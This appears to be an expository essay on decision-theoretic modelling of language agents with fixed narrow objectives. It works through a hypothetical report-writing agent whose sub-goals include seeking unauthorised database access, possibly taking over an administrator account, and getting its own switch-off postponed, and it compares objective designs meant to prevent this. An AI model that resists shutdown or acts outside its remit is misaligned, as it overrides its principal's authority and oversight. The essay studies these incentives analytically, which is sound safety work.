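# Modelling agents with fixed objectives: how sub-goals arise in new settings, and whether narrow agents stay narrow

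## Objectives, sub-goals and three senses of "narrow"

Decision theory studies how an agent that values some results more than others should act when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Principal-agent theory, a related theory in economics, deals with cases in which one party gives a task to another and cannot watch everything the other does. Together, the two theories cover a situation that artificial intelligence has made common. A user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model draws up a plan, and the software around the model carries out the plan, revising it as results come in. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, calls such systems "language agents".

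Most of the tasks that people hand over in this way are small, but that doesn't settle whether an agent with a small task will do only small things. It is easier to show that an agent's behaviour can change while its objective stays the same, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### A choice with numbers

In a constructed example, an office manager asks a software agent to deliver a report to a client by five o'clock. The agent can send the report at once through the office mail server, which today would deliver it on time with probability 0.8. Or it can first obtain access to a second server, which belongs to another department and never fails. The agent would have to wait for that access, which comes through early enough with probability 0.95. Otherwise, the report misses the deadline.

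Decision theorists describe such a case by its acts, its outcomes and the chances that link them. An outcome is a final result, something the agent cares about for its own sake. A *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and here the agent gives 1 to a report that arrives on time and 0 to one that does not. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does that act:

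EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

A *decision tree* is a picture of the same thing. It starts from a choice node, usually a square, with one branch for each act. In this example, each branch leads to a chance node, usually a circle, where chance determines which of the two outcomes occurs.

| Branch | On time (utility 1) | Not on time (utility 0) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
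| Send at once | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Obtain access to the second server, then send | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the second server. In longer decision trees, the agent plans backwards. It works out what it would do at the last choice, assigns that node the expected utility of the best option available there, and repeats this for each earlier choice until it reaches the present. Having access in time is therefore worth 1, because the second server never fails. With no prospect of access, the agent's position is worth only 0.8.

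Utilities carry more information than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry with the umbrella and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking and the chance of rain stay the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so she should leave it.

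So whoever writes down an objective has to decide how much better one outcome is than another. The standard method uses lotteries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces it to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale. The question does not come up in the delivery case, which has only two outcomes. It would come up if the manager also cared whether the other department lost the use of its server for an hour.

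### Final objective and sub-goal

An agent's *final objective* is what it values for its own sake, and its utility function over outcomes represents that objective. A *sub-goal* is a state of affairs that the agent pursues only because reaching it raises the expected value of the final objective. Access to the second server is a sub-goal. It has no utility of its own, and the agent would lose nothing by doing without it if the report could still arrive.

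If technicians repair the office server so that it delivers on time with probability 0.99, sending the report at once is better than the other branch, which has a 0.95 chance of success, so the agent leaves the second server alone. Its final objective still assigns 1 to a report delivered on time and 0 otherwise. The best act has changed because the *setting* (the available acts, their possible outcomes and the probabilities of those outcomes) has changed.

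We would expect any competent planner to keep its final goals while changing its sub-goals. In a paper discussed below, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from being changed, but that it will routinely want to revise its sub-goals as it learns more.

The calculation assumes that the agent has a complete list of its acts, knows the chances, and computes the answer without effort. Herbert Simon objected in the 1950s that real choosers are not like this, and proposed replacing the perfectly rational "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit first,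 even if the computation cost more than the prize. A boundedly rational agent with the report to deliver may never find out that the second server exists, or may mistake the 0.8 for 0.97 and send the report immediately. It can therefore miss sub-goals that would serve its objective and pursue others that would not. This section uses the perfect maximiser because it is simpler, and leaves the modelling of boundedly rational agents for later.

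### The manager and the agent

In economics, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person or group, the *principal*, as a manager acts for shareholders. The principal delegates because the agent has time, skill or knowledge that the principal lacks, and for the same reason the principal cannot easily check what the agent does. This would hardly matter if the two had the same objective, but usually they do not. The office manager wants the report delivered, but she also wants no quarrel with the other department, no breach of the firm's rules and no surprises, and none of these is in the agent's utility function. At five o'clock she may be able to see that the report has arrived but not know which server it went through. Economists call an act that the principal cannot observe directly a *hidden action*, and much of their theory concerns contracts that might keep such acts in line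 with the principal's interests.

Now that we have introduced a principal, we can distinguish three things people may mean when they call an agent narrow.

A *narrow objective* is a final objective that concerns only one task or a limited region of the world. The report agent has a narrow objective because its utility depends only on a single delivery. *Narrow permissions* are a limited set of acts that the agent is allowed or able to take. An account that can only open one folder and send mail through one server has narrow permissions, whatever the objective of the program using it. *Narrow conduct* is behaviour that stays within the task as the principal understands it.

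The manager wants narrow conduct, but at best she can set only the objective and the permissions. The delivery case gives some reason to doubt that either secures the conduct. On the day the office server is unreliable, an agent with a perfectly narrow objective goes after another department's server, which the manager never authorised for the task. This *act outside the remit* follows from the objective and the chances of success, without any hidden ambition.

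Restricting permissions works better here, since an agent that has no means of requesting access cannot request it. But permissions apply to kinds of act, and one permitted kind can include very different actions. Suppose the agent may only send mail. It could still write to the technicians in the manager's name, claim that an important contract is at stake, and get the office server restarted, disrupting everyone else's work. The manager would be appalled, even though each step was permitted.

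In the reverse case, on the day after the repair, the agent is still free to seek access to the second server, with the same risk of delay, but it sends the report through the office server. Its conduct is narrow because of its objective and the repair together, and its permissions played no part. A manager who had watched the agent only on such days would have seen only narrow conduct, and would have little basis for predicting what the agent will do when the server next fails.

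### Where the question comes from

The suspicion that a harmless objective can lead to harmful conduct predates language agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still be harmful. He held that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", or tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His favourite example, in the transcript of a conference talk on the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), is a chess-playing robot. Its utility function rewards winning games and includes nothing about protecting itself or acquiring resources. But the robot can't win games once it is switched off, so actions that let someone switch it off have very low utility, and it will try to prevent that. More computing power and time would improve its chess, so it will try to get those too.

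The argument rests on the claim that advanced systems will come to behave like maximisers of expected utility. Omohundro argues that any other way of choosing leaves an agent open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting fuel without ever being better off by their own standards. A system that examines its own workings would have reason to remove such faults. Tarsney uses expected-utility maximisation in his own formal model but is sceptical of arguments of this type. It is safer to treat the maximiser as a model that may or may not fit a given system, and to look for evidence that it does.

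Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea the form that philosophers now debate. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He noted that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out tax returns, even though doing so serves many human ends. He instead used the term *convergent* instrumental values for sub-goals that serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His candidates were self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

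Bostrom argued that even an agent with a narrow objective can have reason to gather resources widely. A superintelligence that cared only about what happens inside one small volume of space would still have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, in order to calculate how best to use the space and to build stronger defences around it. He added that expansion is worthwhile only if it takes little effort, so an agent that lacks the technology to expand easily, or that has rivals of similar power, may find it not worth doing. Behaviour also depends on circumstances in his closing example, an agent whose sole final goal is to calculate decimals of π. Such an agent would serve human welfare if its situation were arranged so that this produced the most decimals, but if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, it would immediately switch to doing that, with no change in what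 it values.

Bostrom's statement of the thesis makes two claims. The first is that attaining certain instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals and many situations. The second, which he presents as an implication of the first, is that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls these claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and denies that the second follows automatically from the first.

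The delivery case supports his point. After the repair, having access to the second server would still raise the agent's chance of success from 0.99 to 1. But trying to get access would lower that chance to 0.95, because of the risk of delay, so a perfect maximiser does not try.

Thorstad gives a different reason, which is that agents have many goals and a gain in one may not justify a loss in another. Money would serve many of his goals, but he doesn't rob banks, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This is a good reply for agents with many goals, but it seems to apply least to an agent whose objective is narrow in the strict sense. The report agent's utility function has no term for the other department, so the agent has no reason to hold back from using that department's server. Narrowing an objective can therefore remove moral restraints as well as ambitions.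 Thorstad doubts that capable systems will have objectives this bare. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model can recognise considerations the instruction left out, but much weaker evidence about what an agent will do when it has a deadline and can reach a second server.

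Both halves of Bostrom's sentence also leave open how far an agent will pursue a useful thing, a question Thorstad presses. An agent may pursue it a little way and stop. Borrowing a server for ten minutes and taking over the firm's network both count as acquiring resources, but the difference matters a great deal to the manager.

The modelling starts with the sub-goals that a known objective produces in a given setting, then turns to how the objective is worded, because small changes alter what the agent does. It next covers objectives that nobody outside the agent knows, where formal results on convergence help somewhat, and then agents with limited time, knowledge and computing power. After that, the modeller has to check that the objective has stayed fixed before adding the principal and her contracts, followed by limits on permissions and the power to stop the agent. The last step is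 to compare the model with what AI agents have actually done.

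## Working out the sub-goals a fixed objective gives in a particular setting

When a modeller knows an agent's objective, finding its sub-goals is mostly routine. The modeller lists the agent's available acts and the probabilities of their results, then works backwards through the tree as before. Each act leads to a position where a smaller tree, or *subtree*, begins, and Tarsney represents an agent's instrumental goals as its choices between subtrees.

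Take some state of affairs S, such as having a password, that the agent could try to reach before getting on with its task. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, then S is a sub-goal in that setting when

q × V(S reached) + (1 − q) × V(S not reached) > V(no attempt).

V is the value of the best plan available from the position in brackets. An attempt also uses resources, usually time, which lowers both values on the left of the formula.

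### One objective in three settings

The office manager now asks her agent to write the report as well as send it. The agent's utility is 1 if a correct report reaches the client by five o'clock and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a plan is therefore its probability of success.

In setting A, the agent has all the data at hand. If it works directly, it succeeds with probability 0.95. Any extra step takes time and lowers that probability to 0.94.

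In setting B, some of the data are in a database that the agent has no clearance to use. If it starts work right away, it has to estimate the missing figures, and it succeeds with probability 0.60. It can instead try to get access first, which works with probability 0.8. With access, it is in the same position as in setting A but has less time, so it succeeds with probability 0.94. If the attempt fails, it has to estimate the figures with less time, and it succeeds with probability 0.59.

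In setting C, the agent has all the data again, but technicians plan to switch it off for maintenance that afternoon. They have a 0.5 chance of doing so before it finishes, which reduces the value of working directly to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The agent can first try to get the switch-off postponed until the evening, again with a 0.8 chance of success. It then has a 0.94 chance of finishing if the technicians agree and a 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47 chance if they don't.

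| Setting | Work directly | Take the extra step first | Gain from the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: all data at hand | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| B: some data out of reach | 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.59 = 0.87 | 0.27 |
| C: possible switch-off | 0.475 | 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.846 | 0.371 |

The agent has no sub-goal in setting A. Its sub-goal is access to the database in B and a later switch-off in C. The utility function is the same in every row and has no term for databases or for staying on. In C, the agent would stop trying to delay the switch-off as soon as the technicians cancelled their visit, though someone who saw it only in that setting might think it had a will to survive.

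The numbers are invented, but the agent would still make the attempt under many other values. The attempt is worthwhile in B whenever its chance of success is better than 1 in 35, and in C whenever it is better than 1 in 94, because trying reduces the agent's chance of achieving its objective so little. If the attempt's chance of success stays at 0.8, the agent in C would seek a postponement even if the risk of an early switch-off were only about 1.3 per cent. Punishing failed attempts would not help much. If every failure ended the agent's work immediately, an attempt would still be worth 0.8 × 0.94 = 0.752, well above the value of working directly in either setting. Making the attempt itself more of a setback would make a difference. If the request for access took so long that it lowered the agent's chance of achieving its objective by 0.28 instead of 0.01, the agent in B would do no better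 by making it.

Working backwards matters more when there are several choices in a row. Suppose that on one afternoon the data are out of reach and the technicians are also on their way, and that each extra step lowers the chance of success by another 0.01. An agent that has already won a postponement has a 0.59 chance of success if it works directly, and a 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.86 chance if it tries for access. If its request for a postponement has failed, the risk of a switch-off halves those chances to 0.295 and 0.43. It does better to try for access in either case, so asking for the postponement first gives it a 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.43 = 0.774 chance, against 0.30 for working directly. Trying only for access would give 0.435, and trying only for a postponement would give 0.531. Trying for access therefore adds 0.135 if the agent does not ask for a postponement, but 0.243 if it asks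 for one first. Data are more useful to an agent that will still be running when it has them, so valuing each sub-goal separately would underrate both.

The phrase "try to get access" could also mean filling in a request form or guessing a colleague's password. The manager would see a large difference between these. But if both have the same chance of success and take the same time, they have the same value in the model, which then gives no reason to expect one over the other.

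### Testing for an incentive without the probabilities

Modellers seldom have probabilities like these. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) devised a test that needs only a diagram of what affects what. Their *causal influence diagram* has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other features of the situation. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. Roughly, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a feature X if the way its decision affects X matters to its utility, with all the decision's other effects held fixed. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility.

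In setting C, the agent decides whether to work directly or seek a postponement first. This decision affects whether the technicians switch the agent off early and how much time it has for the report, and both of these affect whether a correct report arrives. The diagram therefore has one path from the decision to the utility through the switch-off and another through the time available, so it allows an incentive to control each of them. The overtime that the technicians work because of the postponement is on no such path, since it doesn't affect the report.

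A path shows only that an incentive is possible. To find out whether it is actually there, Everitt and colleagues compare two expected utilities:

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U], under every optimal policy, given what the agent knows when it decides.

A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's decision for each thing it might observe. U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X alone behaved as though the agent had chosen d, while everything else followed from its actual choice. The optimal choice in setting C is to seek a postponement, which is worth 0.846. If the agent spent time on the request but the technicians acted as if it had never asked, its chance of success would be 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47. The two values differ, so the agent has an incentive to influence the switch-off. The gain of 0.371 is the 0.376 from that influence minus 0.005 for the lost time.

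This test can give a different result from the decision tree. If the chance of an early switch-off falls from 0.5 to 0.01, working directly gives the agent a 0.9405 chance of success and seeking a postponement gives about 0.938, so the agent works directly on its report. But if it could get the effect of a request without spending time on one, its chance would rise to about 0.948. The agent therefore still has an instrumental control incentive on the switch-off, even though it doesn't try to control it. The test identifies what the agent would benefit from controlling if control took no time or other resources, while the tree takes those into account. A designer may want to know both results, because control can become easier. If someone adds a button that postpones maintenance with one click, postponement is likely to become a sub-goal.

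The diagram also shows where a designer could intervene. In C, the designer could stop the agent's decision from affecting the switch-off, or write an objective whose value doesn't depend on the switch-off. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. One path from its recommendations to its reward runs through the user's opinions, so the system may gain from changing them. That path disappears if the system is instead rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. They add that the model must predict the clicks of the original user, not of a user already influenced by earlier posts.

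The diagram can't rank incentives by strength, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing "switch-off" with "access" turns the diagram for C into the diagram for B, although the gains are 0.371 and 0.27. The diagram is best used first, to decide which states to calculate gains for.

### The reasons behind an act

An act can have several results, and the agent may have acted for only some of them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, identify these by comparing the act with an alternative. In their simplest definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another act would be just as good were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Their example is a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. If he were sure of the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended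 to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

The definition also covers the means to an end. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that gets beans, works the espresso machine and resists being switched off. It intends each of these steps, because it would not bother with any that were sure to happen anyway. Similarly, the agent in setting C escapes an early switch-off with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 after sending a request. If it had the same chance of escaping while working directly, it would succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, slightly better than the 0.846 it gets by asking, so it would not ask. It therefore asks in order to avoid the switch-off. It does not intend the technicians' overtime, since it would still send the request if they were going to stay late anyway.

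Their full definition adds conditions for harder cases. Several outcomes can together be the reason for an action when none would be enough alone, as with a donor who gives to help, to look generous and to save tax. The definition also does not count outcomes that happen by luck. There is an even chance that the technicians would not have interrupted the agent anyway, and in that case its request did not keep it running.

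Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only what lies on a path from its decision to its utility, the same condition that applies to control incentives. But an agent can have a control incentive without a matching intention, as in the variant with a 0.01 risk, where it would gain from free control over the switch-off but makes no choice in order to affect it. Intention, as they define it, also depends on what the agent believes. If the agent wrongly thinks that the technicians are coming, it will try to postpone a visit that nobody has planned. To predict what an agent will do, a modeller therefore has to fill in the tree with the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong.

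Those beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a version based on behaviour alone. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When they told it to make the user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit, but it stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it would first try to get the user to say "monkey", and it hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. This is a clear case of a fixed objective giving a new sub-goal in a new setting, although the evidence is a few illustrative exchanges in which the model was told exactly how the setting worked.

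Another exchange shows how the behavioural test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him. More likely, the added remark not only fixed an outcome but also drew attention to what the text was about. The same problem would arise in the office, where telling the agent that maintenance is off for the day might also tell it that someone is watching how it reacts.

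### What counts as promoting a goal

All this assumes that an act serves an objective by making success more likely. Philosophers call serving a goal *promoting* it, and disagree about what promotion is. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that claims about dangerous sub-goals depend on the answer. His target is Bostrom's thesis about agents whose goals could be almost anything, but the question also applies to an agent whose objective we know.

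On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline, but it is hard to say what the baseline should be. If it is the chance of success when the agent does nothing, then in setting A a needless extra step promotes the report, since 0.94 is better than 0. Suppose instead that the baseline is the chance of success if the agent doesn't do the act. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job if he writes to either the head of the department or the dean, and who will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but on this baseline it doesn't promote his goal, because he would have got the job anyway.

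The chance of success just before the act is no better as a baseline, because it already reflects what people expect the agent to do. If the manager is 90 per cent sure that the agent in setting B will try for access, she should put its chance of success at 0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.843. Trying for access then seems to add only 0.87 − 0.843 = 0.027, and this apparent gain shrinks as she becomes surer that the agent will try.

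Sharadin's solution is to make promotion *contrastive*. An act promotes a goal only relative to an alternative, and it does so if success is more likely with the act than with the alternative. A decision tree already works this way when the objective has only success and failure. Trying for access rather than working directly promotes the report in B, but taking the extra step rather than working directly does not promote it in A.

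He then uses this contrast to argue against Bostrom. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would plausibly promote almost any goal, but an agent rarely faces just those two options. The worrying claim is that acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would promote almost any goal, and for many goals that is false. An agent that wants a stick of gum, for example, can buy it as surely with a dollar as with a million. Even for an open-ended goal such as calculating digits of π, where more resources would always be useful to have, pursuing extreme resources can be harder and riskier than settling for less.

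The report agent example partly supports Sharadin's view. Suppose that in setting B the agent could also try to take over the administrator's account, which would give it access to every database in the firm, and that this would work with probability 0.3. The report needs only one database, so attempting the takeover is worth 0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.59 = 0.695. Requesting access in the ordinary way is worth 0.87, so the agent does that instead. But if the firm closes the ordinary route, the only alternative to a takeover is working directly, which is worth 0.60, so the agent attempts the takeover. This fits Sharadin's suggestion that making moderate resources easy to get would remove much of the danger. He also expects forced choices between extreme means and none to be rare. That is less reassuring for an agent working in an organisation, where somebody may block the modest option for good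 reasons without checking which options remain.

On a rival account, based on *fit*, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. Someone who wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes her goal with each grain she counts. The account has some appeal for unachievable goals, because an agent may still get closer to them even though the probability of success stays at zero. But access to a database does not, by itself, make the world more like one in which the client has a correct report. Sharadin grants that a necessary means to a goal might count towards fit, but access is not necessary here, since the agent has a 0.60 chance of success without it. On a pure fit account, then, the agent in B has no instrumental reason to seek access, even though access would make success much more likely.

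The choice of account can change what the agent has *reason* to do, but not what an expected-utility maximiser does, which depends on 0.87 being more than 0.60. The contrastive probabilistic account is the right one for predicting what an agent will do, because fit alone would miss the sub-goals in both B and C. Sharadin notes that defenders of fit usually combine it with probability, and argues that this brings back the need for a contrast.

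### Sub-goals as features of an artefact

It is odd to treat a sub-goal as a malfunction if it follows from the objective and the setting together. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) builds an account of AI systems on this idea. For Aristotle, a natural thing such as an acorn has its end within itself, whereas a bed gets its end from the people who make and use it. Fourie treats AI systems as complicated artefacts like the bed, with ends that come from training, deployment and use. He then applies Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, meaning what has to be so if a certain end is to be achieved. A house requires bricks and beams, though bricks have no tendency of their own to become houses. Similarly, if people give a system an end that it has to pursue over time in an environment with scarce resources, it may need to acquire resources, even if no designer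 asked for that.

Fourie distinguishes such cases from accidents, in which separate chains of causes happen to meet. Suppose that the office computers put off maintenance whenever a file is open, and that the agent keeps its draft open because it is writing. As a result, it stays on past the time it was due to be switched off. This fails Ward and colleagues' test for self-protection, though it looks like it, because the agent would keep the file open even if nobody were going to switch it off. The distinction matters in practice because only an agent with the sub-goal of staying on will look for another way to do so if the firm changes the rule about open files.

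Fourie concludes that sub-goals are structural features to be managed, and that people can't eliminate them like software bugs. The worked example supports a weaker version of this. Access to the database raises the agent's chances from 0.60 to 0.87 but isn't required, so "necessity" is too strong a word for it. The manager can also eliminate particular sub-goals quite easily. If she supplies the missing data, setting B becomes setting A and the agent has no use for the database. But she can't guarantee that no later setting will bring a new sub-goal, since the objective stays in place and the settings keep changing. On that reading, Fourie's advice to shape the environment and limit the available acts is sound.

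He also suggests shortening the period over which a system plans. In the example, an agent in B that could not plan beyond its next step would assign no value to access, because access helps only later, when the agent writes the report. It would work directly, and its chance of success would fall by 0.27. The manager may find this loss acceptable, but it is largest in the settings where the sub-goal is most useful, so she will often be under pressure to lengthen the planning period again.

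### Acts missing from the tree

Suppose someone models setting C without knowing that the agent can write to the technicians. The tree then has a single branch and contains no sub-goal. The model predicts that the agent will work steadily, with a 0.475 chance of success. The real agent messages the technicians and has a 0.846 chance of success. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake, because every number in the smaller tree is correct.

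The causal diagram fails in the same way, since without the message there is no arrow from the decision to the switch-off. An arrow can also be missing further along the path. Everitt and colleagues draw two diagrams of one situation, one of which leaves out the arrow from a feature to the utility. Both diagrams fit exactly the same probabilities under any policy the agent might follow, so nobody could tell from a record of its choices and their results which diagram is right. Only the complete diagram shows the incentive. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know the causal relations because they built the agent and chose its objective. That knowledge helps more with a system that picks posts from a menu than with an agent that can write to anyone and run its own programs, because nobody has listed that agent's possible actions.

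Overlooking a possible action harms the prediction far more here than misjudging its chance of success. A modeller who puts the chance of winning a postponement at 0.3, when it is really 0.8, values the attempt at 0.611 and still predicts that the agent will make it, but one who never thought of the attempt can't predict it. The manager can also fail to think of it, which economists call *unawareness*.

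As a precaution, the modeller can start from states instead of acts. For each state that would help the agent, such as being switched off later or having access to the data, the modeller adds a branch for "some other way of bringing this about" and asks how likely it must be to succeed before the agent should try it. In setting C the threshold is 1 in 94, provided that the attempt has no greater downside for the agent than the request did. Few people could rule out a chance that high for an agent with a mail account. The branch is a poor forecast of what the agent will do, because the agent must also think of the act. But it keeps the switch-off on the list of things to watch, even when nobody can yet name an act that would postpone it.

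## Writing a narrow objective, and what each version makes the agent do

We can also use the same three settings to compare objectives. Suppose the manager learns that her agent writes to the technicians, so she decides to word its objective more carefully. She wants reports, but she doesn't want the agent to bother the rest of the office. Her first idea is to make the objective smaller.

People use the phrase "bounded utility function" to mean two things. A function is bounded in *range* if no outcome can score above some maximum. It is bounded in *domain* if only certain outputs, places or times affect the score. The report agent's objective has both bounds, since it can't score more than 1 and it concerns a single report up to five o'clock. The agent still sought access in setting B and a postponement in setting C, so the two bounds together are not enough to prevent such behaviour, though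 each has some effect.

### What the two bounds do

A maximum score stops the agent from preferring unlikely schemes with enormous rewards. Suppose the agent got one point for every report it delivered, with no maximum. A scheme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing 10,000 reports would be worth 10 points on average, so the agent would prefer it to delivering one report for certain. If the total score stops at 1, the scheme is worth 0.001 points and the agent ignores it.

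Narrowing the objective doesn't give the agent a reason to stop trying. The agent still maximises its probability of success, which can keep rising while it is below 1. Suppose the agent has sent a client a report and is 98 per cent sure that the right version arrived. If reading the client's mail would raise that to 99 per cent, and the agent has nothing to lose by it, then doing so serves its objective better than stopping. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) recalls an example that Marvin Minsky gave in conversation around 1990. A system whose only goal is to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

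A bounded domain limits what the agent values, but the agent may still use things outside the domain as means. The report agent has no use for the database after five, so it would not try to keep its access overnight, while an agent that cared about all future reports would. Bostrom's agent cares only about one small volume of space, but it collects resources from far outside that volume.

### Four objectives in the same three settings

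The manager now tries four versions. The table shows what the agent does under each and its chance of delivering a correct report by five.

| Objective | A: all data at hand | B: some data out of reach | C: possible switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maximise the chance of success | works directly, 0.95 | seeks access, 0.87 | seeks postponement, 0.846 |
| 2a. Accept any plan with a chance of at least 0.45 | either plan | either plan | either plan |
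| 2b. Accept any plan with a chance of at least 0.50 | either plan | either plan | seeks postponement, 0.846 |
| 3. As 1, minus 0.30 for an act outside the remit | works directly, 0.95 | works directly, 0.60 | seeks postponement, 0.846 |
| 4. As 1, but credit only work done before the scheduled switch-off | works directly, 0.95 | seeks access, 0.87 | works directly, 0.475 |

Version 1 is the objective that the agent has had all along.

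**Thresholds.** In version 2 the agent accepts any plan that is good enough. At a threshold of 0.45, both plans in C pass. At 0.50, only the postponement passes, so the agent goes to the technicians, as the maximiser did. If the manager wants working directly to be acceptable in all three settings, she can't set the threshold above 0.475, which means the agent will accept plans that fail more often than they succeed.

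Even then, the threshold allows the agent to work directly but does not require it. The agent also needs a rule for choosing between the plans that pass, such as taking the first acceptable plan it finds, which is closer to a limit on its search than to an objective. Without a good rule, a threshold can make things worse. In setting B, a maximiser prefers the ordinary request to taking over the administrator's account, a plan worth 0.695. At a threshold of 0.65, both of these plans pass, but working directly, at 0.60, does not. An agent that chose at random between the acceptable plans would attempt the takeover half the time.

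**Penalties.** Version 3 takes 0.30 off the score whenever the agent does something the manager hasn't authorised. Seeking access in B is then worth 0.87 − 0.30 = 0.57, which is less than the 0.60 for working directly. Seeking a postponement in C is worth 0.846 − 0.30 = 0.546, which is still more than 0.475. A penalty deters an act only if it is larger than the agent's gain from the act, which is 0.27 in B and 0.371 in C. A manager who set the penalty using days like B would therefore find it too small on a day like C.

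She could make the penalty bigger. The maximum score helps because a probability can never rise by more than 1, so a penalty of just over 1 deters every act it applies to, in any setting. If the agent scored a point per report without limit, some gain could always outweigh the penalty.

It is hard to decide which acts a penalty that large should cover. If it covers every request to another department, the agent won't fill in a form that the manager would gladly have signed, so she gets estimated figures. If it covers only a list of acts, the agent can do anything else without penalty. Suppose the list includes messages to the technicians but not messages to a colleague who could write to them. As before, the agent in C would message the colleague if that had a better than 1 in 94 chance of working and took no more time than the original request.

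The agent's choice also depends on whether the penalty applies to each breach or only once. On the afternoon when the data are out of reach and the technicians are also on their way, working directly is worth 0.30, and seeking first a postponement and then access is worth 0.774 before any penalty. If each act outside the remit loses 0.30, doing both is worth 0.174 and doing either one alone is also worth less than 0.30, so the agent works directly. But if the manager deducts 0.30 once for the whole afternoon, however many rules the agent breaks, doing both is worth 0.474, so the agent does both.

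**Time limits.** Version 4 gives credit only for work finished before the switch-off time that was in the technicians' diary when the agent started. In C, the agent has a 0.475 chance of finishing by then if it works directly. If it asks for a postponement first, the chance is 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47 even if the technicians agree, because work done in the extra hours gets no credit. It therefore leaves the technicians alone. In B, nobody is coming to switch it off and the data would help before five, so the agent seeks access as it did under version 1. On the afternoon with both problems, it also seeks access, which raises its chance from 0.30 to 0.435, but doesn't ask for a postponement.

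A small change in the wording undoes this. If the credit runs until the actual switch-off instead of the scheduled one, a postponement lengthens the period that counts, and asking for it is again worth 0.846. Even if the credit stops at the scheduled hour, problems remain. If the technicians sometimes arrive early, the agent gains by holding them off until that hour. If they cancel the visit, the agent has no reason to continue a half-finished report after that hour, which is presumably not what the manager intended.

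If she combined versions 3 and 4, a penalty of 0.30 would be enough to keep the agent working directly in all three settings. Over equal numbers of A, B and C days, about 68 reports in 100 would arrive correct and on time, compared with 89 under version 1. Some of the 21 extra reports under version 1 depended on the postponements she wanted to stop, and others on data access she might have granted if asked.

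### Charging for effects

Instead of listing individual acts, a designer can use an *impact penalty*, which lowers the agent's score for any change to the world beyond what the task requires. Drexler endorses the idea, citing work by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein on "reduced-impact" AI. He argues that if the objective penalises resource use and unintended effects that people care about, better optimisation will reduce those effects. He also suggests that a model trained to predict human approval could help identify which effects people care about.

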